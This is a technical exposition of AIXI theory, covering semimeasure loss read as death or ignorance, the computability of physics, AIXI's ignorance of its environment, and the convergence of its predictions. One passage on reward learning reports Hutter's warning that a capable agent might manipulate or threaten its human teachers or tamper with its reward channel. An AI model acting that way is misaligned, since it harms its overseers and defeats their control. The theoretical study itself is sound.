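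The diagonal argument doesn't apply to this larger class. The average over the class is lower semicomputable, but constructing $z$ would require the average's conditional probabilities, which we can't compute. There is also a reason not to enlarge the class further. AIXI's mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each candidate gives it. Hutter proves that no semimeasure that a program can approximate in the limit, with estimates that may go up and down, does this for all measures of the same kind.

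### Joint probabilities and one-step probabilities

For each candidate, the joint form $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ must be lower semicomputable. Leike points out that this is weaker than requiring the one-step probabilities $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$ to be lower semicomputable.

We multiply one-step probabilities to get joint ones. The product of rising lower bounds is also a rising lower bound, so lower semicomputable one-step probabilities always give a lower semicomputable joint distribution. We divide joint probabilities to recover one-step ones, and a lower bound on the divisor makes the quotient too large.

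The following environment is lower semicomputable only in the joint form. The agent presses $\mathtt{a}$ $n$ times and then $\mathtt{b}$ twice. The first $\mathtt{b}$ gives a 1 with probability 1 if program number $n$ ever stops, and 0.5 if it doesn't. The probability that both presses give a 1 is 0.5 in either case, and any remaining probability isn't assigned to any percept. We can approximate both joint probabilities from below by starting each at 0.5 and raising the first to 1 if we see the program stop.

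The one-step probability of the second reward is the ratio of the two, which is 0.5 if the program stops and 1 if it runs forever. If we could approximate this ratio from below, a lower bound above 0.5 would prove that the program never stops. We could then run the program and the approximation side by side until either the program stopped or the bound exceeded 0.5, which would solve the halting problem.

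Wyeth and Hutter turn an environment into an ordinary distribution over histories, but recovering the environment from that distribution also involves division. They note that the correspondence does not seem to hold if the environment and the distribution both have to be lower semicomputable.

### Missing probability as death

The amount of probability missing after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is

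$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid h,a).$$

Meulemans and colleagues interpret the value a semimeasure gives a string as the probability that a sequence begins with that string. Under this interpretation, some probability is missing at a given point exactly when the sequence might end there. The missing probability is called the semimeasure loss.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the end of the sequence as the agent's death. A policy chooses actions only after complete histories, so if a percept fails to arrive, the agent can never act again. The paper proves that for an agent that maximizes expected reward, this loss of probability is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. Hutter had already treated a robot's flat battery as a death followed by zero reward in 2003.

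Death has value 0 whatever the other rewards are, though nobody chose that value. If all rewards are positive, anything else is worth more than death, so AIμ avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses death whenever it can. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here it can. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to make an agent suicidal, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

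AIXI can't learn from its own death. Suppose that one candidate gives the agent a 10% chance of dying in each cycle, and another is identical except that it is safe. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous candidate relative to the safe one by 0.9. After 50 cycles, the odds have fallen to about 0.5% of their initial value, even if the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the probability of dying in the next cycle goes to zero along the actions it actually takes. It may still expect to die if it did something else, such as jump off a cliff, because an agent that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

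AIXI's original action rule requires a program to produce output up to the last cycle, $m$. A program that would give rewards for ten cycles and then stop producing output before cycle $m$ contributes nothing, not even those ten rewards. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative definition of value and compare it with a recursive one, which counts every reward received before the output stops. The equivalence between missing probability and a death state holds for the recursive definition.

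### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that produces no further output might also have failed to make a prediction. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a real chance of death. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

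On this view, a semimeasure stands for a whole set of probability measures, called a credal set. It contains every measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The missing probability can go to any continuation, in any proportions. To evaluate a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a nonnegative total reward $R$ is

$$\int_0^\infty\nu(R\ge b)\,db.$$

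The Choquet integral adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to a total reward of at least $b$. For an ordinary probability measure, the result is the expected reward. For a semimeasure of the kind AIXI uses, it is the lowest expected reward under any measure in the credal set, so an agent that maximizes it is maximizing its worst-case expected reward over that set.

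One of their examples shows how the interpretation can change a decision. In each cycle, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Action 1 is safe, but half of the probability goes missing each time the agent chooses action 2. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights add up to 1.

If the agent always chooses action 1, it earns 1 in every cycle, for a total of 1. If it always chooses action 2, the probability of a percept in cycle $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so the weight of the cycle times this probability is $4^{-t}$, which sums to 1/3 over all cycles. If missing probability means death, the policy has value $2\times1/3=2/3$. If it means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1, the smallest in the environment. The agent then gets at least 1 in every cycle, plus an additional 1 with the probability that the semimeasure assigns to a reward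 of 2, for a total of $1+1/3=4/3$.

Solomonoff's normalization, the simplest way to remove missing probability, divides the probability of each possible percept by the sum of those probabilities. Here it would make a reward of 2 certain.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | action 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | action 2 |
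| Normalization | 1 | 2 | action 2 |

If we subtract 1 from both rewards, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 1. The values under the ignorance interpretation also fall by 1, to 0 and 1/3, so the choice stays the same. Under the death interpretation, the values also become 0 and 1/3, so the agent switches from action 1 to action 2. The two interpretations now agree because the worst possible continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they always agree if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. With the usual reward range from 0 to 1, AIXI therefore makes the same choices under both interpretations.

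The Choquet integral also has a technical advantage. For lower semicomputable environments and suitable utility functions, the value it assigns to a computable policy is lower semicomputable. This isn't true in general under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst, and they think a better-justified form of normalization may exist.

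### Is the physical world computable?

AIXI's guarantees assume that the true environment is computable. For an agent in the real world, this is an assumption about physics, but it concerns only the probabilities of the agent's percepts. The percepts themselves can be random, because an unpredictable result, such as that of a quantum measurement or a coin toss, can still have computable probabilities.

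Leike gives two reasons to assume that the environment is computable. First, quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories in their current form, and nothing observed so far suggests an incomputable universe. Second, a region with finite volume and finite energy can contain only a finite amount of information, according to a 1981 result by Jacob Bekenstein. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that such a region can also change its state only a finite number of times per second.

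Even if a region holds only finite information, the laws that govern it must also be computable. For example, a machine with a single button and two possible rewards is incomputable if it gives one of them with probability $\Omega$. The logician Robin Gandy dealt with part of this problem by adding an assumption about symmetry. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, describe his argument and extend it to quantum theory. Gandy's argument assumes that information has a bounded density and a bounded speed, and that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and at all times. We can then divide space into cells that each have finitely many states. In a short interval, only nearby cells can affect a cell, so a finite table gives its next state. Because the same table applies everywhere, one program can simulate the whole system.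 Without this uniformity, each cell could follow its own rule, and the infinite collection of rules might be incomputable.

The conclusion is known as the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine can. The physicist David Deutsch has proposed adopting it as a basic principle of physics. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) instead derives it from Gandy's assumptions, which have a simpler logical form. The paper also points out that in quantum theory, even if a cell's state has finitely many dimensions, the numbers that describe it could have infinitely many digits and so encode an infinite amount of information. The argument therefore works only if physics also restricts which numbers can occur.

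General relativity might provide another way around the thesis. In some of the spacetimes it allows, a computer could run for an infinite time while an observer elsewhere waits only a finite time for its signal. István Németi and Gyula Dávid proposed a concrete device of this kind in 2006. A logician could program the computer to search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and signal if it found one. If no signal arrived by a certain time, the logician would know that the axioms are consistent, which no Turing machine can establish by such a search. Wüthrich (2014), in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation…*, proposes a quantum method for communication between the computer and the observer. He thinks the truth of the physical thesis may depend on quantum gravity, for which there is no established theory.

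The physicist Michael Nielsen found measurements that the mathematics of quantum mechanics permits but that would produce incomputable results. He concluded that they probably can't be performed in nature, because the Church–Turing thesis is so well established. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* rejects this inference because the evidence for the original Church–Turing thesis concerns what counts as a step-by-step calculation and has no bearing on what physical systems can do.

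In 2003, Hutter called the possibility of incomputable physics "not too weird". He thought such physics could make AI on ordinary computers impossible, but didn't expect it to, because the part of the world that matters to humans seems mainly computable. Roger Penrose had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the brain must rely on incomputable physics. Hutter found the argument clever and nearly convincing, but thought it had loopholes. He was more worried that evolution might have used its enormous computing power to store something like the first digits of $\Omega$ in our genes. Those digits would be a compact table of answers to problems that no general method can solve. If human reasoning depends on such a table, no short formula for intelligence could lead to an efficient algorithm.

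Sterkenburg considers the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature isn't "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". For pure prediction, he examines a way to avoid the claim, which is to require only that a predictor do nearly as well as every computable predictor, whatever sequence nature produces. A weighted average of all computable predictors meets this requirement, since its total loss exceeds that of any one of them by at most a constant. But by the diagonal argument the average isn't computable, so no one could use it.

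## What it means that the agent does not know the environment

The true environment $\mu$ must be computable, but infinitely many environments are, and AIXI starts without knowing which one it faces. Formally, this means that $\mu$ does not appear in AIXI's action rule.

### Planning and learning

AIμ and AIXI follow the same action rule, except that AIμ uses $\mu$ where AIXI uses the mixture $\xi$, its weighted sum over programs. AIμ is therefore a family of agents, one for each environment. If we replace the parity machine with another machine that has the same two buttons, AIμ becomes a different function from histories to actions, while AIXI does not change.

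In Leike's terms, AIμ plans, while AIXI also has to learn. A planner knows the true environment, so it is mathematically clear which policy is best, and the difficulty is finding that policy with limited computation. A learner also has to work out the environment from its observations, which Leike considers fundamentally harder. The two problems traditionally belong to different fields. In Hutter's course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, known environments fall under planning, decision theory and control theory, and unknown ones under reinforcement learning and adaptive control theory.

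AIμ needs its history too. If $\mu$ involves chance, each percept reveals the outcome of a chance event, which Hutter notes was not available to the agent at the start, just as a poker player who knows the exact odds still has to look at the cards. AIμ learns these outcomes from its history but never revises $\mu$ itself.

To see what an agent loses by not knowing $\mu$, suppose there is also a reversed parity machine, on which $\mathtt{b}$ returns a 1 with probability 0.9 after an even number of $\mathtt{a}$ presses and 0.1 after an odd number. An agent with three cycles faces either the original parity machine or the reversed one, and considers them equally likely. Its best policy is to press $\mathtt{b}$ first as a test. If the result is 1, it presses $\mathtt{b}$ twice more; if the result is 0, it presses $\mathtt{a}$ and then $\mathtt{b}$. This is also the best policy for the coin-tossing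 machine from an earlier section.

| Policy | Expected total on the standard machine | Expected total on the reversed machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathtt{a}$, $\mathtt{b}$, $\mathtt{b}$ (AIμ for the standard machine) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| $\mathtt{b}$, $\mathtt{b}$, $\mathtt{b}$ (AIμ for the reversed machine) | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Test first, then react | 0.93 | 2.53 | 1.73 |

Compared with the right AIμ, the uncertain agent loses 0.87 on the standard machine and 0.17 on the reversed one. The loss is larger on the standard machine because the test uses up the cycle in which AIμ would have pressed $\mathtt{a}$.

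### Three senses of knowing

"Knowing the environment" can mean that $\mu$ occurs in the agent's definition, that $\mu$ has nearly all the weight in the agent's belief over candidate environments, or that the agent's predictions match those of $\mu$. AIμ knows its environment in all of these senses from the first cycle.

Some of the programs in the sum that defines AIXI compute $\mu$, but nothing in the definition identifies which ones. Whether AIXI's beliefs and predictions come to agree with $\mu$ depends on its experience.

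If $\mu$ has a weight of 0.99, the agent's prediction for any next percept differs from $\mu$'s by at most 0.01, because the other candidates share only the remaining 0.01. But the agent can also predict well without giving $\mu$ most of the weight. Suppose that an agent at the standard machine has two candidates with equal weight, the standard machine itself and a "flat" machine on which $\mathtt{b}$ always gives a reward with probability 0.1, no matter what came before. If the agent only ever presses $\mathtt{b}$, both candidates correctly predict a reward with probability 0.1 in every cycle, so their weights stay at 0.5 forever. If the agent pressed $\mathtt{a}$ once, it would give the next $\mathtt{b}$ a 0.5 chance of a reward, when the true chance is 0.9.

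| Agent at the standard machine | $\mu$ in its definition | Belief in $\mu$ | Predicted chance that $\mathtt{b}$ pays next (truth: 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIμ | yes | 100% | 0.1 |
| Candidates: standard and reversed, before the first cycle | no | 50% | 0.5 |
| The same, after ten presses of $\mathtt{b}$ and one reward | no | 43 million to 1 | almost exactly 0.1 |
| Candidates: standard and flat, after any number of presses of $\mathtt{b}$ | no | 50% | 0.1 |

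Predictions can succeed even when $\mu$ is not a candidate. In one of Leike's examples, a coin lands heads with an incomputable probability $r$. Solomonoff's predictor has no hypothesis with exactly this probability, but it has one for every fraction, including fractions as close to $r$ as we like. Its predictions for the next toss therefore become accurate, except in a vanishing share of cycles. An agent's beliefs can also move away from the truth. As long as Martin and colleagues' agent, which can't observe its own death, survives, it shifts weight from the true, dangerous environment to a safe version of it.

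### What AIXI starts with

AIXI doesn't start from nothing. Its definition fixes the form of the interaction and leaves the content open:

| What the definition fixes | What the agent has to find out |
|---|---|
| The set of actions | What the actions do |
| The set of percepts | What the percepts mean |
| The cycle, with one percept after each action | How each percept depends on the history and the action |
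| Which part of the percept is the reward | What earns rewards |
| The lifetime or horizon, $m$ | How to use that time |
| The universal machine $U$, and with it the initial weight of every program | Which programs predict correctly |

The choice of actions and percepts can make a task easier or harder. In Hutter's example, an agent that learns tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor also has to learn to see and draw. He expects the choice to introduce no bias if the sets of possible actions and percepts are simple enough, such as all strings of $2^{16}$ bits. The environment can also model a game in which both players move at once, by ignoring the agent's latest action until it has sent its own percept. AIXI isn't given the rules of any game, so it has to learn which moves are legal from the rewards and observations that follow them.

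Of the items in the table, the initial weights have the most influence. Hutter considers it an advantage that AIXI's definition includes them, since Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of a prior open. In his early work he also treated the choice of $U$ as an unimportant detail and the horizon as the only nontrivial choice. Leike and Hutter (2015) withdrew the claim that $U$ is unimportant in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For pure prediction, changing $U$ changes the error bounds only by a constant, but no such result is known for AIXI. They give examples in which an unlucky or malicious choice of $U$ makes AIXI misbehave drastically. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, a bad prior can make AIXI follow an inferior policy forever, provided that the policy yields enough reward in the true environment.

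### Rewards the agent does not know

In most applications, designers can't write down the goal any more easily than the environment. Hutter deals with both problems at once by putting the reward into the percept. Suppose that $\mu'$ gives the probabilities of observations and that a function $R$ determines the reward from the history, the action and the observation. We can combine them into one environment:

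$$\mu(o_k r_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)=\begin{cases}\mu'(o_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)&\text{if } r_k=R(h_{<k},a_k,o_k)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that doesn't know $R$ is then an agent that doesn't know $\mu$. Hutter presents the construction with losses instead of rewards and concludes that it absorbs "all possible unknowns" into $\mu$.

For example, suppose a lamp turns green with probability 0.7 and red with probability 0.3 after every button press. The agent knows these probabilities but doesn't know which color earns a reward of 1. It has two candidate environments:

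| Percept | Probability if green earns the reward | Probability if red earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| green, 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| green, 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| red, 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| red, 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every percept is impossible in one of the two columns, so the agent learns the reward function in a single cycle. It needs no separate method for learning goals.

Hutter puts "solution" in quotation marks when he introduces this construction, and it does have a limit. $\mu$ includes the process that produces the numbers in the reward channel, which may differ from what the designers want. If a human teacher gives the rewards, $\mu$ includes how the teacher might make mistakes or give in to pressure. An agent can therefore learn $\mu$ correctly and still act against the designers' wishes. Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward.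 Where there are no humans to manipulate, he thinks AIXI might tamper with the reward channel directly, though he expects it not to do so if tampering would endanger its long-term survival.

### The argument for leaving μ out

The reasoning behind AIXI's definition has four steps:

1. We want a single agent for all computable environments.
2. A policy that is optimal in one environment is generally not optimal in another.
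3. The agent's definition therefore can't contain $\mu$.
4. All the agent's information about which environment is the true one must therefore come through its history.

The first step is to state the goal, which Leike formulates as the general reinforcement learning problem of choosing one policy that maximizes expected reward in whichever environment of a given class the agent is in. He deliberately leaves open how much reward the agent may give up in one environment to gain more in another. The two parity machines show why the problem can't be solved perfectly. The only optimal first action is $\mathtt{a}$ on the standard machine and $\mathtt{b}$ on the reversed one, so no policy is optimal on both.

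They also show why the agent's definition can't include $\mu$. If we wrote the standard machine into the definition, the agent would earn 0.2 on the reversed machine, less than an agent that always presses $\mathtt{b}$. We could instead leave $\mu$ as a parameter, as the definition of AIμ does, but then someone would have to solve the learning problem and supply $\mu$ before the agent could act.

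The last step holds because a policy's only input is the history. The history is empty before the first cycle, so AIXI takes the same first action in every environment with the same possible actions, possible percepts and lifetime. If two environments have produced the same percepts so far, it takes the same next action in both.

The argument is hard to fault if we accept the goal, but not everyone has to accept it. Genewein and colleagues mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for AI systems meant to be useful in ours. They reply that restricting the set of worlds requires strong additional assumptions, at least implicitly. A milder option is to keep all the worlds and choose a different universal machine, which changes how much weight each world gets.

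#### When designers know something

The designers of a real agent usually know a good deal about its environment, and they can put this knowledge in the prior. If the designer of the three-cycle agent is 90% sure that the machine is the standard one, the agent should skip the test and press $\mathtt{a}$, $\mathtt{b}$, $\mathtt{b}$, which has an expected total of 1.64. This plan is best whenever the designer's confidence is above about 73%.

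Hutter prefers to leave the prior unchanged and present knowledge about the environment in the first few percepts, in any format. He measures the benefit with Kolmogorov complexity. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $K(\mu\mid z)$ is the same length when the program may also read a text $z$. His bound on the total prediction error is proportional to $K(\mu)$. If the first percept is $z$, the bound becomes roughly proportional to $K(\mu\mid z)$. For an environment that takes a million bits to describe, a manual $z$ that supplies all but a thousand of those bits would make the bound about a thousand times smaller. A short program must be able to interpret the manual, but the agent does not need to know in advance which program that is.

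Unlike a better prior, the manual arrives only after the agent's first action, so the agent has to survive long enough to use it. Hutter concedes that a robot with a limited battery can't start from scratch. Animals have reflexes and innate behavior, and humans have years of protected childhood. He also admits that if the first percept contained special-purpose algorithms, it would be "cheating" to claim that nobody had built any into the agent. How ignorant AIXI is therefore depends partly on where we draw the blurred line between building an agent and training it.

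#### How ignorant is an agent with a universal prior?

Although AIXI does not know the environment, it starts with a precise weight for every program, and therefore with precise predictions about everything. It knows the mixture $\xi$ completely, and it learns only by eliminating programs that contradict the history.

AIXI has beliefs about $\mu$, but it does not know $\mu$. If the shortest program for $\mu$ is 1,000 bits long, that program starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$. AIXI is a learner because it chooses its actions using $\xi$, while $\mu$ generates its percepts. If $\xi$ generated the percepts, AIXI would know its environment.

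### Is there a true environment?

One could also object that there may be no true distribution for the agent to be ignorant of. Hutter distinguishes two views of probability. For an objectivist, probabilities are real features of the world, such as how often a coin lands heads in the long run. For a subjectivist, they measure how strongly an agent believes something. Hutter cites Richard Cox's 1946 result that degrees of belief must obey the ordinary laws of probability if they satisfy a few plausible rules.

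Hutter regards the subjectivist view as the most relevant one in AI, but his theory uses both objective and subjective probabilities. He treats the true distribution $\mu$ as objective and the agent's beliefs $\xi$ as subjective, and asks how closely $\xi$ comes to match $\mu$. Similarly, his course treats the probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the data as objective and the prior probabilities of the hypotheses as subjective.

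It is often unclear what the objective probability of a single event would be. An example from the course is the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. One could call it undefined, because nobody has run the experiment for tomorrow. It could also be 1, because the sun has risen every day so far, or 1 minus the share of stars that explode per day. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives $(d+1)/(d+2)$ after $d$ sunrises, which is 1,001/1,002 after a thousand days. Hutter concludes that we should expect the sun to rise whichever justification we choose.

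The same ambiguity affects $\mu$. After its toss, the coin-tossing parity machine behaves exactly like either the standard machine or the reversed one. AIμ for this machine uses the average of the two, which is also the distribution used by an agent that considers both machines equally likely. The two agents therefore take the same actions, although the 50% is a property of the machine in the first case and of the agent's beliefs in the second.

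A strict subjectivist could therefore do without $\mu$, since AIXI needs only $\xi$ to act. If the world is deterministic, the "true environment" would be whichever function turns the agent's actions into percepts. But this reading makes computability a much stronger assumption. A very short program can describe a fair coin if $\mu$ may involve chance. If $\mu$ has to be the actual sequence of results, it is almost certainly incomputable, and even the first million tosses almost always take about a million bits to describe.

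Other agents make the question harder, because what one agent experiences then depends on how the others behave. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) requires that an agent's true environment not depend on the agent's own policy. The paper proves that the environment formed by a game and the other players' policies meets this condition. Suppose I win a coin-matching game if my choice equals my opponent's, and my opponent picks heads with probability 0.6. If I pick heads with probability $p$, I pick heads and win with probability $0.6p$. Dividing by $p$ gives my chance of winning when I pick heads, which is 0.6 whatever $p$ is. The proof cancels the agent's policy in the same way for games of any length. It assumes that the other players can't read the agent's policy, as the predictors in Newcomb's problem can.

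### How μ defines performance

Although $\mu$ is absent from AIXI's rule, we still need it to judge how well the agent does. The value $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward when the policy $\pi$ acts and $\mu$ generates the percepts. Hutter calls this the true or generating value. AIXI maximizes $V_\xi^\pi$, the total reward it expects according to its own beliefs, and the two values can differ greatly. The agent that tests the parity machine first expects a total of 1.73, but on the standard machine its true value is 0.93. An agent that was certain it faced the reversed machine would act optimally by its own beliefs and expect 2.7, but it would get 0.3 on average there.

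We could try to judge agents without choosing a particular $\mu$ by averaging their performance over all environments with AIXI's weights, as the Legg–Hutter score does. Leike and Hutter conclude that this score is entirely subjective, because it depends so heavily on the choice of universal machine. We could instead require Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it if the class contains all computable environments. An agent that always presses $\mathtt{a}$ gets no reward on either parity machine, but it is still Pareto optimal because some computable environment rewards exactly that behavior.

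## What the agent uses instead, and what it can learn

The true environment is one of the candidates in AIXI's mixture, $\xi$, so AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. It may still never find out that other actions would have been better.

### The mixture ξ

Leike and Hutter define the mixture in two ways. The first is a sum over candidate environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

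Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $\nu$'s index in the list of candidates. The weights sum to at most 1.

The second definition is a sum over programs, as in AIXI's action rule. It adds up $2^{-\ell(p)}$ for every program $p$ whose output begins with the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when the universal machine also reads the actions $a_{1:t}$. Suppose a 100-bit program simulates three tosses of a fair coin by reading one more bit for each toss. Adding the three bits gives eight possible programs of 103 bits, each with a different outcome. Each outcome therefore gets the weight $2^{-103}$, which is the simulator's weight, $2^{-100}$, times the outcome's probability, 1/8. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2011 that both definitions lead to the same class of mixtures, although the two definitions can give different values for a given machine.

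The mixture $\xi$ has the same type as an environment, and its percepts don't depend on later actions because no candidate's percepts do. AIXI is the agent that would be optimal if $\xi$ were the true environment. Leike and Hutter point out that $\xi$ is lower semicomputable, so it is one of the candidates it mixes.

### How experience changes the weights

After a history $h_{<t}$, the weight of a candidate is

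$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

A candidate's weight is its share of the whole sum. Each new percept multiplies the weight by the probability the candidate gave that percept, divided by the probability the mixture gave it. Candidates that predicted better than average gain weight, and those that predicted worse lose it. The agent's actions are not evidence for or against any candidate, because no candidate assigns probabilities to them.

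The mixture's next prediction is the average of the candidates' predictions under the current weights. Leike shows that the same is true of the value of any fixed policy:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

The equation becomes an inequality for the best achievable value, $V^*$. $V_\xi^*$ is at most the weighted average of the $V_\nu^*$, because an agent that knew which environment it was in could use a different policy in each.

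### Two machines and three cycles

Consider again the agent with three cycles that gives a weight of 1/2 each to the standard parity machine and the reversed one, on which $\mathtt{b}$ usually pays when the count of $\mathtt{a}$ presses is even. Its first press leads to one of three situations:

| First press and reward | Probability under $\xi$ | Weight of the standard machine | Weight of the reversed machine | Best continuation | Expected further reward |
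|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathtt{b}$, 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $\mathtt{b}$, $\mathtt{b}$ | 1.64 |
| $\mathtt{b}$, 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $\mathtt{a}$, $\mathtt{b}$ | 0.82 |
| $\mathtt{a}$, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $\mathtt{b}$, $\mathtt{b}$ | 1.00 |

The two machines give a first reward from $\mathtt{b}$ with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, so the mixture predicts it with probability 0.5. If the agent receives that reward, the weight of the reversed machine rises from 0.5 to $0.5\times0.9/0.5=0.9$.

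Pressing $\mathtt{b}$ first is worth the same 1.73 as before, and pressing $\mathtt{a}$ first is worth only 1.00. Pressing $\mathtt{a}$ gives no reward on either machine and no information about which one the agent faces.

An agent that knew its machine would expect 1.8 on the standard one and 2.7 on the reversed one, or 2.25 on average. The difference of 0.52 is the value to this agent of learning which machine it has before the first cycle. More cycles would give the agent more time to use what it learns, but it learns only by pressing $\mathtt{b}$. If it presses only $\mathtt{a}$, its weights stay at 1/2 each.

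### Why the predictions converge

The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them belongs to the true environment. If we drop all the others, we get

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\ \ge\ w(\mu)\,\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

for all actions and percepts. This property is called dominance. However long the history gets, $\xi$ never gives it less than a fixed fraction of its true probability.

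Dominance limits the total prediction error. Take the logarithm of $\mu/\xi$ for the whole percept sequence. It is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, and it is also the sum of the logarithms of the one-step ratios $\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)/\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$. The expected value of each one-step logarithm under $\mu$ is never negative. If there are only two percepts, 0 and 1, it is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictions. Adding up these differences gives

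$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid h_{<k},a_k)-\mu(1\mid h_{<k},a_k)\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}=\tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln2$$

Since the infinite sum is finite, the differences go to zero with probability 1. Solomonoff proved this bound for passive prediction, up to a constant. Hutter extends it to agents by the same reasoning, in which the actions are "pure spectators".

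With two machines of weight 1/2 each, the bound is about 0.347. If the agent always presses $\mathtt{b}$, the expected squared error is 0.16 in the first cycle, 0.058 in the second and 0.035 in the third, which adds up to about 0.25. For an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347. The expected number of cycles in which the agent's prediction is off by 0.1 or more is then at most about 35,000, however long the agent runs.

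To evaluate a policy, the agent needs to predict the whole future as well as the next percept. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that dominance is enough for this too. With probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ give to any future event shrinks to zero, as long as the agent follows the policy $\pi$ in question. If we scale values to lie between 0 and 1, two values can't differ by more than this largest difference. Leike therefore concludes that

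$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to0$$

with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. This is called on-policy convergence. Leike proves it for several other ways of learning as well. One of them keeps no average at all and trusts the single candidate with the best combination of a short program and a good fit to the history.

### What the agent doesn't learn

On-policy convergence concerns only the policy the agent follows. To act optimally, the agent would also have to know how much reward other policies would bring. The agent that presses only $\mathtt{a}$ correctly expects no reward, so its estimate of its own value is exact from the start. But it assigns probability 0.5 to getting a reward from $\mathtt{b}$, when the true probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and this error never shrinks.

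That agent was following a bad policy. The same thing can happen to an agent that acts optimally given its beliefs. Suppose that the agent faces the standard parity machine but also considers the flat machine, on which $\mathtt{b}$ always pays with probability 0.1. It lives forever, each reward loses 10% of its value for every cycle of delay, and we scale values so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If the agent always presses $\mathtt{b}$, it gets 0.1 on either machine. If it presses $\mathtt{a}$ once and then always $\mathtt{b}$, it gets $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ on the standard machine and $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ on the flat one. When the standard machine has weight $w$, the experiment is worth

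$$0.81\,w+0.09\,(1-w)=0.09+0.72\,w$$

which is more than 0.1 only if $w$ is above 1/72. Suppose the program for the standard machine is seven bits longer than the program for the flat one. Its weight is then 1/129, so the agent presses $\mathtt{b}$. Both machines predict the result equally well, the weights don't change, and the agent faces the same decision in the next cycle. It presses $\mathtt{b}$ forever and earns 0.1 when it could have had 0.81.

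A more patient agent would try $\mathtt{a}$. If rewards lose only 1% of their value per cycle, the threshold falls to 1/792. But every fixed discount rate has a threshold, and a short enough program for the flat machine would keep the standard machine's weight below it. Leike and Hutter describe this as the basic problem with agents like AIXI. Because these agents discount the future, they have to start collecting rewards before they have explored enough, and their initial biases remain.

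### Hutter's convergence result and AIXI's behavior

The convergence of $\xi$ to $\mu$ is not sufficient for AIXI's actions to converge to those of AIμ. Hutter acknowledged this in 2003, a few pages after writing that the convergence "gives hope" that the actions could converge too. In the last example, the agent's predictions agree with $\mu$ in every cycle, but it never takes the action that AIμ would take first. Hutter's theorem compares $\xi$ and $\mu$ on the actions in the history, but choosing an action also depends on what would happen after the other available actions.

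If the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, this distinction disappears. In weather forecasting, for example, the same day's weather shows how every possible forecast would have done. Hutter calls such environments passive, and for them he has a bound on the loss. If $L_n$ is the expected loss in $n$ cycles of a predictor that knows $\mu$, the extra loss from using $\xi$ is at most

$$2K(\mu)\ln2+2\sqrt{L_n\,K(\mu)\ln2}$$

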